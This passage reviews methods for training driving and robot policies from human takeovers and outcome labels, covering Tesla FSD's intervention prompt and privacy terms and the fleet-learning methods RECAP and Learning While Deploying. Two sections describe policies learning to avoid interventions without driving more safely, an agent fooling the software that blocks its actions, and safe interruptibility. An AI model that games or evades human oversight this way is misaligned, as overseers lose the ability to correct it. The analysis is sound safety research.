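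A neural network, the *trajectory scorer*, then ranks the candidates. One part of its training raises the score of the candidate closest to the recorded path. This part counts for only a tenth as much in the six seconds before a takeover, when the recorded path is a doubtful model. In those six seconds, training also uses an *unpaired preference loss*:

loss = ln(1 + e^(score of recorded path − average score of the alternatives))

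The average gives extra weight to high scores. If the alternatives average 1, the loss is 1.31 when the recorded path scores 2 and 0.31 when it scores 0. Training therefore lowers the scores of paths that led to a takeover relative to the alternatives as a group. TakeAD's loss needs a pair in which the driver's action is preferred to the policy's. Ren and colleagues avoid such pairs because the car never finished its planned path, so the log cannot show that this path was worse.

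The unpaired loss also handles needless takeovers better. It lowers the score of the recorded path, which includes the driver's interruption, but the policy's original plan is still among the alternatives and can end up with the highest score.

Finally, the team retrains the policy by imitation. In the six seconds before a takeover, the team replaces the recorded path with the path the scorer rates highest, provided that path scores more than 0.1 higher. In a sample of the training data, this replaced 34 per cent of the paths in that window. The car does not need to run the scorer.

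The team tested the policies in reconstructed scenes from takeovers that they had kept out of training. The table gives the proportion of scenes in which each policy succeeded:

| Type of scene | Scenes | Deployed policy | Plain imitation | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 86.9% | 84.9% | 92.7% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 61.4% | 79.0% | 82.5% |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 49 | 40.8% | 38.8% | 51.0% |
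| Junction | 189 | 67.7% | 74.1% | 77.3% |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 47 | 42.6% | 63.8% | 72.3% |
| All | 587 | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |

Plain imitation succeeded in 26 more scenes than the deployed policy, and the full method succeeded in 37 more than plain imitation. In one scene, a pedestrian stepped into the car's path. The deployed policy braked at about 2.5 m/s² and hit the pedestrian, while the retrained policy braked earlier and harder, at about 3.8 m/s², and stopped in time.

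The team also trained a policy directly to maximise the scorer's output, but the policy succeeded in only 77.3 per cent of scenes. They suspect that its paths drifted away from those the scorer had learned to judge, a common problem with learned rewards.

### What the ablations show

Ren and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time. The full method scored 81.4 or 81.5 per cent, depending on the comparison, because the number of valid scenes varied slightly.

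| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 81.4–81.5% |
| Corrections shifted by 0.5 seconds only | 75.3% |
| Corrections shifted by up to 1.5 seconds | 75.9% |
| No random versions of the policy's paths | 73.2% |
| Five random versions of each path instead of three | 78.6% |
| Scorer trained only on closeness to the recorded path | 77.2% |
| Scorer trained with paired preferences | 76.3% |
| Replacement whenever a candidate scores higher | 79.4% |

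Most of the benefit of shifting came from adding the 2- and 2.5-second shifts. This suggests that many corrections should have started at least two seconds earlier, but the paper gives only one result per setting, so part of the improvement may be due to chance. More candidates did not always help, since five random versions of each path did worse than three.

The paired version comes closest to testing TakeAD's approach on real drivers. It treated the recorded takeover path as the preferred one and did slightly worse than a scorer with no preference loss. The difference is only five scenes, but it fits the view that real drivers, who sometimes look away from the road, provide less reliable corrections to learn from than a program does.

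Replacing recorded paths without restriction changed 78 per cent of them and lowered the success rate, so the scorer's rankings were not good enough to justify replacing the recording everywhere. On ordinary expert driving, the scorer's top-ranked candidate was on average 1.56 metres from the human's path over six seconds, while the closest candidate was 0.33 metres away.

None of these tests took place on the road. In the reconstructed scenes, other traffic repeats its recorded movements and cannot react to the car. The checks the paper lists cover collisions and valid output, so a car might also score better just by being more hesitant. No type of scene tests navigation, the most common reason for takeovers. Ren and colleagues write that a company could send such updates to customers' cars over the air, but they do not report anyone doing so.

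### Late, needless and missing takeovers

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, give further evidence that the cause of a takeover lies earlier than the takeover itself. They analysed 2,843 takeovers from robotaxi tests in Beijing and Guangzhou and rebuilt two types of typical case in CARLA, one in which a cyclist or pedestrian rushes across the road and one in which an overtaking car cuts in sharply. They then trained the policy in these scenes. When training started from the moment of the takeover, the policy hardly improved, because it had already made its mistake by then.

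To find a better starting point, the software predicts where each road user will go, based on the traffic that the policy met in its original training. It takes the cause of the takeover to begin when someone's actual movement had a predicted probability below 0.01 per cent, and practice starts from that moment. If a cyclist rushed out, for example, the cyclist does so again in some runs and behaves normally in others, so that the policy doesn't learn to stop for every cyclist.

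| Training for people rushing across | Passed | Collided | Got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the recorded takeover | 55% | 45% | 0% |
| Practice from a random moment | 49% | 12% | 39% |
| Practice from the identified cause | 82% | 0% | 18% |

Blaming the wrong moment made the car safer but so timid that it often failed to get through.

Zhou and colleagues also note that drivers sometimes take over casually, although they do not report how often. If their software finds no unusual movement by other road users, it classes the takeover as casual and discards it. They tested this filter on 2,400 frames of normal driving, treating each as if a driver had taken over. It correctly found no cause in 92.5 per cent of them, and in 99.7 per cent when it considered only road users within 20 metres. But the test included no real casual takeovers, in which the driver may have reacted to something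 that looked odd. The filter would also discard a takeover caused by a real failure if other road users were behaving normally, such as when the car misjudges an ordinary junction.

The results from Ren and colleagues are weak evidence that many takeovers do not prevent a crash. With no driver to help, the deployed policy got through 71 per cent of their test scenes, which were reconstructed from takeover logs. However, the reconstructions may differ from the real events, and drivers can have good reasons to take over even when no collision is imminent.

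Takeovers that should have happened but didn't are harder to study because the log doesn't record them. Suppose the car passes a cyclist with 40 centimetres to spare while the driver is looking at the mirror. Peng and colleagues' method treats the pass as acceptable, and human-gated DAgger collects no data from it. Ren and colleagues' method leaves automated driving in the training data unchanged unless it falls within the six seconds before a takeover, so the policy would learn to repeat the pass. Better processing of takeovers can't correct this, so developers need another source of information, such as measured clearance.

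### Avoiding the takeover instead of the danger

If each takeover lowers a policy's reward, the policy can improve its score by driving more safely or by giving the driver less cause for alarm. Safer driving usually alarms drivers less, but not always. Suppose a car can pass a parked van in two ways. If it slows down and crosses the centre line to leave plenty of room, drivers take over 5 per cent of the time, and the risk of hitting someone who steps out is 1 in 100,000. If it passes smoothly and closely, drivers take over only 1 per cent of the time, but the risk is 1 in 10,000. If the only penalty is 1 per takeover, the dangerous pass scores −0.01 on average and the safe one −0.05. The safe pass would score better only if a crash carried a penalty of more than about 440 takeovers.

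None of the driving studies here reports a car on the road that learned to do this, but related behaviour has appeared in experiments. Peng and colleagues' policy learned to provoke takeovers when takeovers brought reward. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) cites a case in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the software blocking its dangerous actions.

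Training on stored logs weakens the incentive to keep drivers calm, because the policy cannot try out different behaviour on them. But a company that repeatedly retrains its policy and keeps the version with the fewest takeovers still selects for versions that keep drivers calm. Takeover rates have a similar weakness as a measure of safety, because they can fall when drivers become calmer even if the driving is no safer.

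### Safe interruptibility

A related problem is that machines can learn to resist interruption. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside, which is more important and earns a larger reward. When it rains, an operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside. Suppose fetching earns 1, sorting for the same time earns 0.6, and rain interrupts half of the trips. Fetching then earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Its designers wanted it to fetch boxes and never meant the interruptions to be part of the task.

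Orseau and Armstrong call a learning algorithm *safely interruptible* if interruptions during training do not change what it finally learns. In the long run, the policy has to act as well as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. Whether an algorithm meets this definition depends on how it updates its value estimates. Two classic algorithms differ in one term:

Q-learning: new estimate = reward + γ × value of the best next action

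Sarsa: new estimate = reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

Suppose a car can overtake a cyclist or wait, and waiting is worth 8. After the car pulls out, the policy's best next action is worth 10, but half the time the driver takes over and brakes, which is worth 2. If the discount factor γ is 1 and pulling out itself earns no reward, Q-learning values overtaking at 10 and learns to overtake. Sarsa values it at 6, the average of 10 and 2, and learns to wait.

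Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible but Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update uses an action drawn from the policy instead of the one the interruption imposed. The proofs require a finite number of states and a policy that keeps trying every action in every state. Interruptions therefore cannot be certain from the start, because the agent would never learn what happens beyond them.

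Langlois and Everitt extended the analysis to any change an outside system makes to a policy's actions. Algorithms that search for the policy with the highest observed reward have an incentive to avoid such changes, either by steering towards situations with less oversight or by choosing actions that look acceptable to the overseer. Q-learning has no incentive to do either, but it also fails to learn from changes that matter, such as damage to the machine's motors.

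These results do not carry over to training on takeovers, mainly because they assume the reward is correct without the interruptions. In the cyclist example, Q-learning is right to ignore the driver only if overtaking really is worth 10. If the driver braked because the reward left out the cyclist's safety, ignoring the takeover preserves the error. A developer who penalises takeovers makes them part of the task, so Q-learning will learn to avoid them.

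The algorithms and conditions differ as well. Many driving researchers use PPO and GRPO, which adjust the policy according to what happened after its actions, including any takeover. Both are policy-search algorithms, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such algorithms can easily be made safely interruptible. A car on a public road also can't try every action in every situation.

Developers can still keep takeovers out of the reward, as Zhou and colleagues do. In their system, takeovers determine which scenes the policy practises, but the reward in those scenes depends on speed, progress and collisions, so keeping a driver calm does not increase it. This method still requires a simulator that predicts collisions correctly, and the policy never practises the dangers that drivers failed to notice.

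## What owners report and what companies do with it

A log can show that a driver braked, but not whether the driver saw a child, disliked the speed or wanted to take another street. Tesla asks its owners for the reason. Its release notes, its privacy terms and press reports describe much of what it collects from owners but little of how it uses their answers.

### The question after a takeover

Early testers of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software had a snapshot button for flagging poor driving. According to Cihak's *FSD Beta v11*, version 11.3.1 replaced the button with a request for an audio message from the driver explaining why automated driving ended. Drivers could ignore the request, and it later began disappearing from the screen after a few seconds.

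In late April 2026, with version 14.3.2, Tesla began requiring drivers to explain why they had intervened. Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’* reports that the new prompt had no dismiss button and stayed on screen, even in Park, until the driver picked a reason or recorded a voice note. Tesla North's *Tesla Refines FSD Intervention Screen with Slicker, Less Obtrusive Design* (2026) reports that the prompt asks "Why did you intervene?" and offers four answers: Preference, Discomfort, Navigation and Critical.

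Tesla went through three designs in quick succession. The first offered Preference, Comfort, Critical and Other. Owners complained that they had no good way to report a wrong route, so Tesla replaced Other with Navigation. Navigation was the most common reason for taking over among the Chinese drivers whose logs Ren and colleagues analysed, so if Tesla's owners resemble them, the first design had a large gap. The third design shrank the panel, which had been blocking the controls for navigation, climate and gear selection. A later release, listed in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11*, still asked for a reason.

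The prompt appears just after the takeover, when the driver may still be dealing with whatever caused it. Fred Lambert, Electrek's editor, calls this a distraction and recommends a dismiss button and a timeout. Drivers can leave the panel unanswered until the car has stopped, but by then they may have several takeovers to remember.

### What Tesla discloses about training

Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14.3.3* reproduces release notes that mention an upgraded reinforcement learning (RL) stage. To improve how the car handles small animals, Tesla focused this training on harder examples and added "rewards for better proactive safety". For complicated traffic lights, it used "hard RL examples sourced from the Tesla fleet". It also searched the fleet's data for rare events in which objects hang or lean into the car's path.

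These notes confirm that Tesla trains FSD with rewards and that its fleet supplies some of the training situations. They don't define proactive safety, so the reward could be for an outcome, such as the distance left between the car and a crossing animal. It could also be for slowing down whenever an animal is near the road. Knox and colleagues would count that as shaping, and it could reward a car when it brakes for a cat asleep on a wall.

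Tesla's *Article 39*, its application for European approval, describes the core of FSD as a neural network that imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans". Imitation followed by reinforcement learning would fit both descriptions. But Tesla has not published a reward formula or its weights, or disclosed whether an owner's label ever enters a reward. Lambert argues that compulsory labels give Tesla a cleaner training signal, but this is Lambert's inference. Lambert has also seen some driving problems improve after reporting them, though Tesla might have fixed them anyway. In the release notes, Tesla asks owners only to "help Tesla improve Self-Driving" by selecting a reason.

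Suppose a driver brakes because the car is following a van too closely, then taps Discomfort. Tesla could use the label to find the recording and add the situation to the car's training. It could also count such labels to compare software versions, or lower the reward when the car follows that closely. The release notes fit the first use best, although software could also find hard examples without labels, for instance by searching for sudden braking.

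It is also unclear whether Tesla counts the labels. The company claims a 25-fold improvement in critical interventions for version 15, but Anderson (2026), in *Tesla's FSD Update Looks Like Something Out Of A Video Game*, notes that Tesla did not explain how it reached the figure. "Critical" may or may not mean the option that owners tap.

### How much a label is worth

Several drivers told Lambert that the categories don't always match their reason for taking over, so they tap a random option to clear the screen. Nobody has published how common this is, but even a modest amount of random tapping can distort the data on dangerous takeovers because they are rare.

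Suppose that 50 of 1,000 takeovers are truly critical. Four fifths of drivers choose the correct label, and the rest tap one of the four options at random. On average, the labels come out as follows:

| Takeovers | Labelled Critical | Labelled something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly critical | 42.5 | 7.5 | 50 |
| Not critical | 47.5 | 902.5 | 950 |
| All | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

Only 47 per cent of the takeovers labelled Critical are actually critical. Just one in twenty non-critical takeovers gets that label by mistake, but there are 19 non-critical takeovers for every critical one.

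If Tesla knew the proportion of random taps, r, it could correct the total:

true critical share = (share labelled Critical − r ÷ 4) ÷ (1 − r)

In this example, that gives (0.09 − 0.05) ÷ 0.8, or 5 per cent, which is correct. Staff could estimate r by reviewing a sample of recordings. The correction does not identify which of the 90 takeovers were critical, so a person or a program still has to check each one before the company trains on it.

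Uncorrected counts would also understate progress. If better software reduced the truly critical takeovers by 80 per cent, from 50 to 10 per 1,000, the number labelled Critical would fall by 36 per cent, from 90 to 58. Only 15 per cent of those 58 labels would be correct.

False labels do the least harm when developers use the labels to search for recordings. A reviewer can discard a Critical label if the car was cruising down an empty road, and can check the log to see how hard the driver braked or how close the nearest vehicle was. Developers would find about 42 critical takeovers with the compulsory prompt, instead of 5 with an optional prompt that only a tenth of drivers answer, all of them honestly. Reviewers would also have to go through about 48 false alarms.

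Putting the labels directly into a reward would be riskier. Suppose a reward deducts 100 points for a takeover labelled Critical, 1 for Discomfort and nothing for the other two labels. If a fifth of drivers tap at random, their taps contribute an average of 0.2 × (100 + 1) ÷ 4 = 5.05 points to the penalty for each takeover, whatever its cause. The average penalty is then 5.05 points for a takeover to change the route and 0.8 × 1 + 5.05 = 5.85 for one due to real discomfort. Training would push the car to prevent the driver from choosing another street almost as strongly as to prevent discomfort.

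Random taps average out predictably, but other errors may favour one answer. If the 20% of drivers who are in a hurry always tapped Preference, every Critical label would be right, but 10 of the 50 critical takeovers would be labelled Preference. Reviewing only the recordings labelled Critical would not reveal this error, and collecting more labels would not correct it.

Drivers can also clear the prompt by double-tapping the microphone button on the steering wheel, which sends an empty voice note. This avoids a false label, but the drivers most likely to want to dismiss the prompt quickly may be those who have just avoided a crash.

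### The counter of miles without a takeover

Version 14.3.3 added a live count of the miles driven since the last takeover, and the app shows the owner's longest streak. Chuck Cook, an experienced FSD tester, warned that the display "incentivizes not disengaging when it might be necessary", according to Tesla Oracle. The compulsory prompt adds to that incentive, because a driver who takes over has to answer a question as well as losing the streak.

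Neither Cook's warning nor the published release notes include data on whether the counter changes drivers' behaviour. If it does, Tesla's figures could improve even though the car drives no better. Suppose drivers normally take over 100 times over a given distance, and 20 of those takeovers are necessary. If the counter leads them to skip 30, including 3 necessary ones, the takeover rate falls by 30 per cent, but the car goes through three more dangerous situations without help. The log would contain no takeover or label for any of those three.

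The same update gave FSD, Tesla's robotaxis and its remote parking feature a single shared model. A fall in takeovers after the update could therefore come from better driving, from the counter or from both. Tesla could separate the two effects by showing the counter in a randomly chosen half of the cars running the same software.

A streak also ends with any takeover, whatever the reason. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* describes a test drive in which Sawyer Merritt wanted a different parking space from the one the car chose. Tapping another space did nothing, so Merritt had to switch to manual control, select the space and turn FSD back on. He took over because of a touchscreen limitation, which had little to do with how well the car drove.

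### Learning one owner's habits

Version 15, which Tesla began releasing in November 2026, uses owners' behaviour more directly. The release notes, as listed in TecStudio's *Tesla começa a liberar FSD v15 com foco em placas* (2026), describe a navigation model that learns from the routes the fleet prefers, for now only at the start and end of a trip. FSD also uses the owner's parking history to choose parking spaces.

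Tesla's FSD v15 slows down when it detects a speed camera. *Tesla FSD v15 startet* (Schock, 2026) reports that if the driver overrides this twice at the same camera, the car no longer slows there. This could work without reinforcement learning, because the car only needs to store the camera's location and count the overrides. The rollout began with newer Model Ys in the United States and Canada.

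Two overrides are weak evidence of what a driver wants. If the limit is 50 km/h and the car slows to 40 for a camera, one driver may press the accelerator only to return to 50, while another may want to pass at 65. The published descriptions mention no difference in how the car treats these drivers after each has overridden it twice in a week. Tesla has not disclosed whether it also trains the shared model on these overrides. If it did, and treated each override as a preference for the driver's action over the policy's, as some methods for learning from takeovers do, the whole fleet would learn to drive faster past cameras.

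Learning routes from the fleet raises a similar problem on a larger scale. Suppose 70 of every 100 Teslas reach a supermarket through a narrow residential street because it saves half a minute. A navigation model that always copies the majority will send every car that way, and the people who live on the street have no way to register a preference. If Tesla then counts those automated trips as evidence of what drivers prefer, the apparent preference for that street rises from 70 to 100 per cent, although no driver has changed their mind.

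### When an owner's wish conflicts with other people's

Owners are unlikely to report faults that suit them. The Belgian non-profit Johanna.be published a test in September 2026 in which FSD exceeded the limit in 55 per cent of the 30 km/h zones it drove through and averaged 44 km/h in these zones. TecStudio reports that the car's screen showed a limit of 50 in most of them, so the software had apparently missed the sign. The test used version 14.2.2.6, according to Anderson, so it does not measure version 15. A driver who is happy at 44 km/h has no reason to take over and will never see the prompt, though pedestrians might give quite different feedback.

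In its European application, Tesla also asks for permission for FSD to exceed limits it has read correctly, in some cases, to match the surrounding traffic. Its evidence includes 708 randomly selected European samples in which FSD was above the limit. In 98 per cent of the high-speed cases, the car drove no faster than the median speed of the traffic around it. The safety argument is reasonable, because a car much slower than the traffic can be a hazard. But the comparison uses other drivers as the standard, so a Tesla driving at 44 km/h in a 30 km/h zone passes if everyone else is driving at 44. It also doesn't measure the effect on people trying to cross the road.

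Some driving decisions don't depend on the owner's preferences. A 2023 recall notice, Tesla's *Recall Remedy Description from Vehicle Software Release Notes for 2022.45.10*, describes how FSD decides whether to stop at certain yellow lights. The criteria are how hard the car would have to brake, how long it would take to enter and leave the junction, and how far across it would get before the light turned red. Regulators can also overrule owners' choices, as NHTSA in effect did when Tesla disabled rolling stops for drivers who had enabled them.

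One way to decide which habits a car may learn is to use the rulebooks of Censi and colleagues, with the owner's taste as the lowest-ranked rule. Taste would then decide only between options that the rules on safety, law and courtesy leave tied. The car could usually learn a favourite parking space, but it could not learn to pass a speed camera above the limit, because the law ranks keeping to the limit higher. A car that always kept to the limit would have little reason to slow for cameras. Slowing for them mainly protects the owner from a fine, while neighbours would presumably like the car to slow down on the rest of the street too.

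This separation matters more because Tesla uses a shared model. A preference stored in one car affects that car and the people around it, but one trained into the shared model could also affect robotaxi passengers who may never have asked for it.

### Consent and privacy

According to Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice*, a car processes camera data on board by default. Tesla can receive camera recordings for fleet learning only if the owner consents to Data Sharing, a setting the owner can change on the touchscreen at any time. Tesla also states that it does not sell or rent personal data and that the fleet data it reviews is anonymous. It links data to a particular vehicle only for remote diagnostics, for service or during a critical safety event.

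The exception for safety events covers the recordings that matter most for this kind of training. Drive Tesla Canada's *Your Data Belongs To You* includes an older Tesla table from when the software was still called FSD Beta. The table shows that after a safety event, Tesla could link camera recordings, location and speed to the owner's account. For owners using FSD Beta, this included data from the camera inside the car.

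Tesla sets different terms for other people in its *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice* and its *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice*, which covers the company's own test cars.

| Source of the data | What Tesla collects | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' cars | Camera recordings for fleet learning | Owner's consent |
| Early-access robotaxi rides | Analytics from outside and cabin cameras, and sound detection | On by default |
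| Tesla's test cars | Sensor data for training and validation | Tesla's "legitimate interest" |

A robotaxi rider can also trigger a safety event by using the emergency stop, which plays a role similar to an owner's takeover.

In each case, the cameras also record pedestrians and other drivers, who have not been asked for consent. A household robot would raise the same problem in a more private setting, since its cameras could record guests and children as well as the owner who accepted the terms.

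Consent also affects what a company can learn. If owners in one city are more likely than owners elsewhere to refuse to share recordings, the training data will include fewer of that city's difficult junctions. A company could reduce the gap by sending its own test cars there. It could also make refusal harder, but that would weaken its claim that owners had agreed to share.

Owners of other brands have reason to be cautious too. A 2023 Mozilla Foundation study of 25 car brands' privacy terms found that 84 per cent of the brands share or sell personal data, according to Axios' *Tesla ranks poorly on protecting customers' data, report finds* (2023). More than half would give data to law enforcement after an informal request. Tesla scored below standard on all of Mozilla's privacy and security criteria, including customers' control over their data and the trustworthiness of its AI. The study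 predates the compulsory prompt by almost three years, but drivers might still reasonably want to know who else could hear a voice note they record after a near miss.

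## Robot fleets that learn from their own work

When a robot folds a shirt or packs a box, a person can inspect the result and mark the attempt as a success or a failure. This makes the feedback simpler to interpret than a driver's takeover. Several robots run the same policy while people label the outcomes, reset the scene and sometimes take control to correct a mistake. Developers then train the policy on the pooled, labeled trajectories, send the new version to every robot and repeat the process.

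Pooling data across a fleet captures rare failures sooner. If a robot makes 15 attempts an hour and a failure happens once in 100 attempts, one robot will produce an example about every seven hours, while 16 robots will produce more than two an hour.

HIL-SERL, a 2024 method, combined demonstrations, takeovers and the robot's own attempts in this way. In such training, half of each batch comes from a separate store of human actions, so those actions keep their influence even when people rarely step in (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026, *BEE*). HIL-SERL learned difficult tasks quickly but trained a new policy from scratch for each one (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Learning while Deploying*). The systems below instead start from a VLA that already has broad skills.

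### RECAP: predicting the time to success

RECAP is the method that Amin and colleagues, at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, used to train π0.6*. A person labels each attempt, and the label determines the reward:

| Step | Reward |
|---|---|
| Last step of a successful attempt | 0 |
| Last step of a failed attempt | −C |
| Every other step | −1 |

The robot takes 50 steps a second, so a shirt folded in 100 seconds scores about −5,000, and a faster fold scores higher. The failure penalty, C, has to be large. If it were 1,000, a robot that spilled the coffee after 10 seconds would score about −1,500, much better than one that took 100 seconds to make a good espresso. Amin and colleagues do not give the value of C.

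The value function uses the camera images and the instruction to estimate a value from −1 to 0, where 0 means success. The network assigns a probability to each of 201 bins on this scale, and training raises the probability of the bin that matches what happened. If a task has a 200-second limit and the bins are evenly spaced, each bin represents one second of remaining work.

Suppose the network predicts an 80 per cent chance of finishing in 40 seconds, which is −0.2 on the scale, and a 20 per cent chance of failing, which is −1. The value is the weighted average, −0.36. The advantage is the reward for one second of work, −0.005, plus the change in value. If the robot straightens a sleeve and the value rises to −0.33, the advantage is −0.005 − 0.33 + 0.36 = +0.025. If it drops the shirt and the value falls to −0.45, the advantage is −0.095.

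RECAP then trains the policy on all the data, marking each action with the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". An action usually has to be more than just better than average to count as positive. In most tasks, about 40 per cent of the data from the robot's own attempts counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, where training on demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy, the team counted only the top 10 per cent. When the robot is working, it always receives the positive label.

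The tag changes behaviour by selecting among things the robot has already done. If a robot picks up a shirt by the collar in 80 per cent of attempts and by the sleeve in 20 per cent, and a fifth of the collar grips and four fifths of the sleeve grips are tagged positive, each grip accounts for half of the positive examples. When given the positive tag, the policy will use the sleeve about half of the time instead of a fifth. The next round of attempts can shift the balance further, but the robot will not learn a third grip through RECAP unless one occurs by chance or a human operator produces it. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their method explores little.

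Expert operators also take over during some attempts, and RECAP tags all their corrections as positive. The team treats corrections mainly as a way to fix large mistakes. Taking over disrupts the work, even experts are inconsistent, and corrections do little to improve overall speed.

The main comparison is with the same model after training on demonstrations of the task, before it learned from its own attempts.

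| Task | Time limit | New attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 300 in each of two rounds | Over 90% success, 50% more items an hour |
| Fold varied laundry, scored on button-up shirts | 500 s | 450, plus 287 with corrections | Output more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Make a double espresso | 200 s | 414, plus 429 with corrections | Over 90% success, output more than doubled |
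| Assemble, label and stack a box | 600 s | 600, plus 360 with corrections, in each of two rounds | About 90% success at folding and at labelling, output doubled |

Output here means successful attempts per hour, so it depends on both speed and reliability. For box assembly, output fell after the first round and doubled only after the second. The robots also made espresso for 13 hours, folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for over two hours and assembled boxes for real packaging in a factory.

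In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, which the earlier policy often failed to do. After two rounds of RECAP, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time. According to the paper's main text, this took no human corrections, but the appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same experiment. The result is therefore weak evidence that outcome labels alone can correct a recurring failure.

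Amin and colleagues also tried PPO on the T-shirt task with the same data, and it did much worse. PPO needs the probability of each action, which is hard to calculate for a model that generates smooth movements from random noise. The team could keep training stable only by allowing very small changes to the model.

### Learning While Deploying: updating as the robots work

RECAP collects hundreds of attempts, then stops to retrain. Wang and colleagues, most of them at the robot maker AgiBot, instead update the policy while the robots are working. They used 16 two-armed robots and a single policy for eight tasks. Four are grocery restocking tasks, such as opening a freezer and putting the right product inside. The other four, which take three to five minutes each, are making tea, making fruit juice, making a cocktail and packing shoes.

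The reward is 1 if an attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise. It includes no time penalty, but the discount factor of 0.9999 has a similar effect. At 30 steps a second, a success three minutes away has a discounted value of 0.58, and one five minutes away has a value of 0.41.

Training starts with 652 hours of stored data, about half of it demonstrations. The rest includes successful and failed attempts by earlier policies, and 188 hours of "play", in which people deliberately explored ways to fail. The robots then work for four hours, adding about 60 robot-hours of new data. Operators take over when they see a need. Their corrections go into the data and, like any other actions, receive a reward that depends on how the attempt ended.

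A network called the critic estimates the return from a given situation and a one-second sequence of actions. A second network takes only the situation as input and predicts how the critic's estimates are distributed over the actions in the data. The distribution shows how much the robot could gain by choosing better actions, which an average would hide. For example, if the data contain ten ways of gripping a teapot in some position, seven worth 0.2 and three worth 0.8, the average is 0.38, but the robot could get 0.8 by choosing one of the three better grips.

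Training therefore uses a quantile, the level below which a chosen share of the estimates fall. The share depends on how uncertain the prediction is:

share = base − 0.3 × uncertainty

The base is 0.6 for stored data and 0.9 once the robots are working. Uncertainty runs from 0, when all the probability is in one bin, to 1, when it is spread evenly over all 201 bins. In the teapot example, uncertainty is about 0.12, which gives shares of roughly 0.57 and 0.87. The position is worth 0.2 in the first stage and 0.8 in the second. The value estimates become more optimistic when the robots can try the better grip and produce new evidence about it. In tests on the four long tasks, replacing the distribution with a single estimate lowered the score from 91 to 78 per cent.

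Training then uses the critic's estimates to change the policy, which generates a movement by starting from random numbers and refining them in several steps. The estimates show which changes to a finished movement would raise the expected return, such as tilting the teapot slightly further. Sending this information back through all the refinement steps at once is slow and unstable, so Wang and colleagues use Q-learning with adjoint matching, which converts it into a separate target for each step. The target follows the earlier formula for keeping a policy close to its starting point, with the estimated return as the reward and β set to 2. If one movement has an estimated return 0.2 higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises by about 11 per cent. This change is small, but it applies throughout a task that lasts several minutes.

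| Training | Grocery tasks | Long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 84% | 68% | 76% |
| Human-gated DAgger | 96% | 73% | 85% |
| RECAP | 95% | 77% | 85% |
| Learning While Deploying, stored data only | 97% | 79% | 88% |
| Learning While Deploying, in full | 99% | 91% | 95% |

The long tasks also took 24 seconds less on average than with the policy trained on demonstrations. The 95 per cent combines success rates for the grocery tasks with step-by-step scores for the long ones, where a step that needed a second try or had a small flaw counts as half, so it is not a rate of completed tasks. A long task has five to eight steps. If each step succeeded 91 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the robot would complete all of them in 47 to 62 per cent of attempts.

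The methods also had different data. RECAP did not receive the hours of play, although it had two rounds of about 60 robot-hours each. The comparison within the team's own system is cleaner because the stored data was the same. Four hours of live training raised the score on long tasks from 79 to 91 per cent.

### Collective Experience Learning: using failures to find successes

Finding enough people to correct 96 robots is difficult. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University, AgiBot and Infinigence AI, presents a method that needs no corrections after the initial training. Operators still mark each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene. The paper calls the general approach Collective Experience Learning.

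There is no value function. The policy learns by imitating the robots' own successful attempts, and failures determine which parts of those attempts it practises most. When a robot fails, the software does the following:

1. It takes up to three seconds of the recording, ending a third of a second before the attempt ended.
2. It compares these moments with every successful attempt in storage, using features of the camera images and the positions of the joints. The match can stretch in time, so a slow movement can match a faster one.
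3. It selects the ten attempts with the closest matches and adds a second before and after each matching part.
4. It raises the priority of the actions in those parts, which makes them more likely to appear in training.

The priority of a one-second sequence of actions changes after each search:

new priority = 0.88 × old priority + share of the sequence inside a retrieved part

New data start with a priority of 0.5. The priority of a sequence entirely inside a retrieved part rises to 0.44 + 1 = 1.44, while that of a sequence outside falls to 0.44, so the policy now trains on the first about three times as often as the second. If the robots keep failing to insert a plug, successful insertions will keep gaining priority.

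This addresses a weakness of imitating successes. Every successful attempt contains every stage of the task, so the easy stages get as much practice as the hard ones. In the paper's simplified mathematical model, the benefit of practising a stage is proportional to the square of its failure rate. Practising a stage that fails 40 per cent of the time is therefore 16 times as beneficial as practising one that fails 10 per cent of the time. The proof assumes that the search favours the stages that fail most, and that practising one stage does not affect the others.

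The team trained a separate policy for each of five tasks and tested each policy 120 times on two robots that had supplied no training data. People operating the robots by remote control also made 120 attempts at each task.

| Task | Robots in training | Before | After | RECAP | Human operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% | 95.0% | 90.8% |
| Fold a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% | 91.7% | 82.5% |
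| Plug in a charger and put away a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% | 82.5% | 71.7% |
| Screw together a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% | 85.0% | 83.3% |
| Package a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% | 75.0% |

The improvement with flowers is one more success in 120 attempts, but the other improvements are substantial. The human scores are a poor measure of what people can do with their own hands. The six operators' success rates at packaging phones ranged from 25 to 95 per cent.

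Fleet size made a large difference to phone packaging. Each robot worked for the same length of time, so a larger fleet also collected more data.

| Robots | None (starting policy) | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 79.2% | 50.8% | 70.8% | 86.7% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 98.3% |

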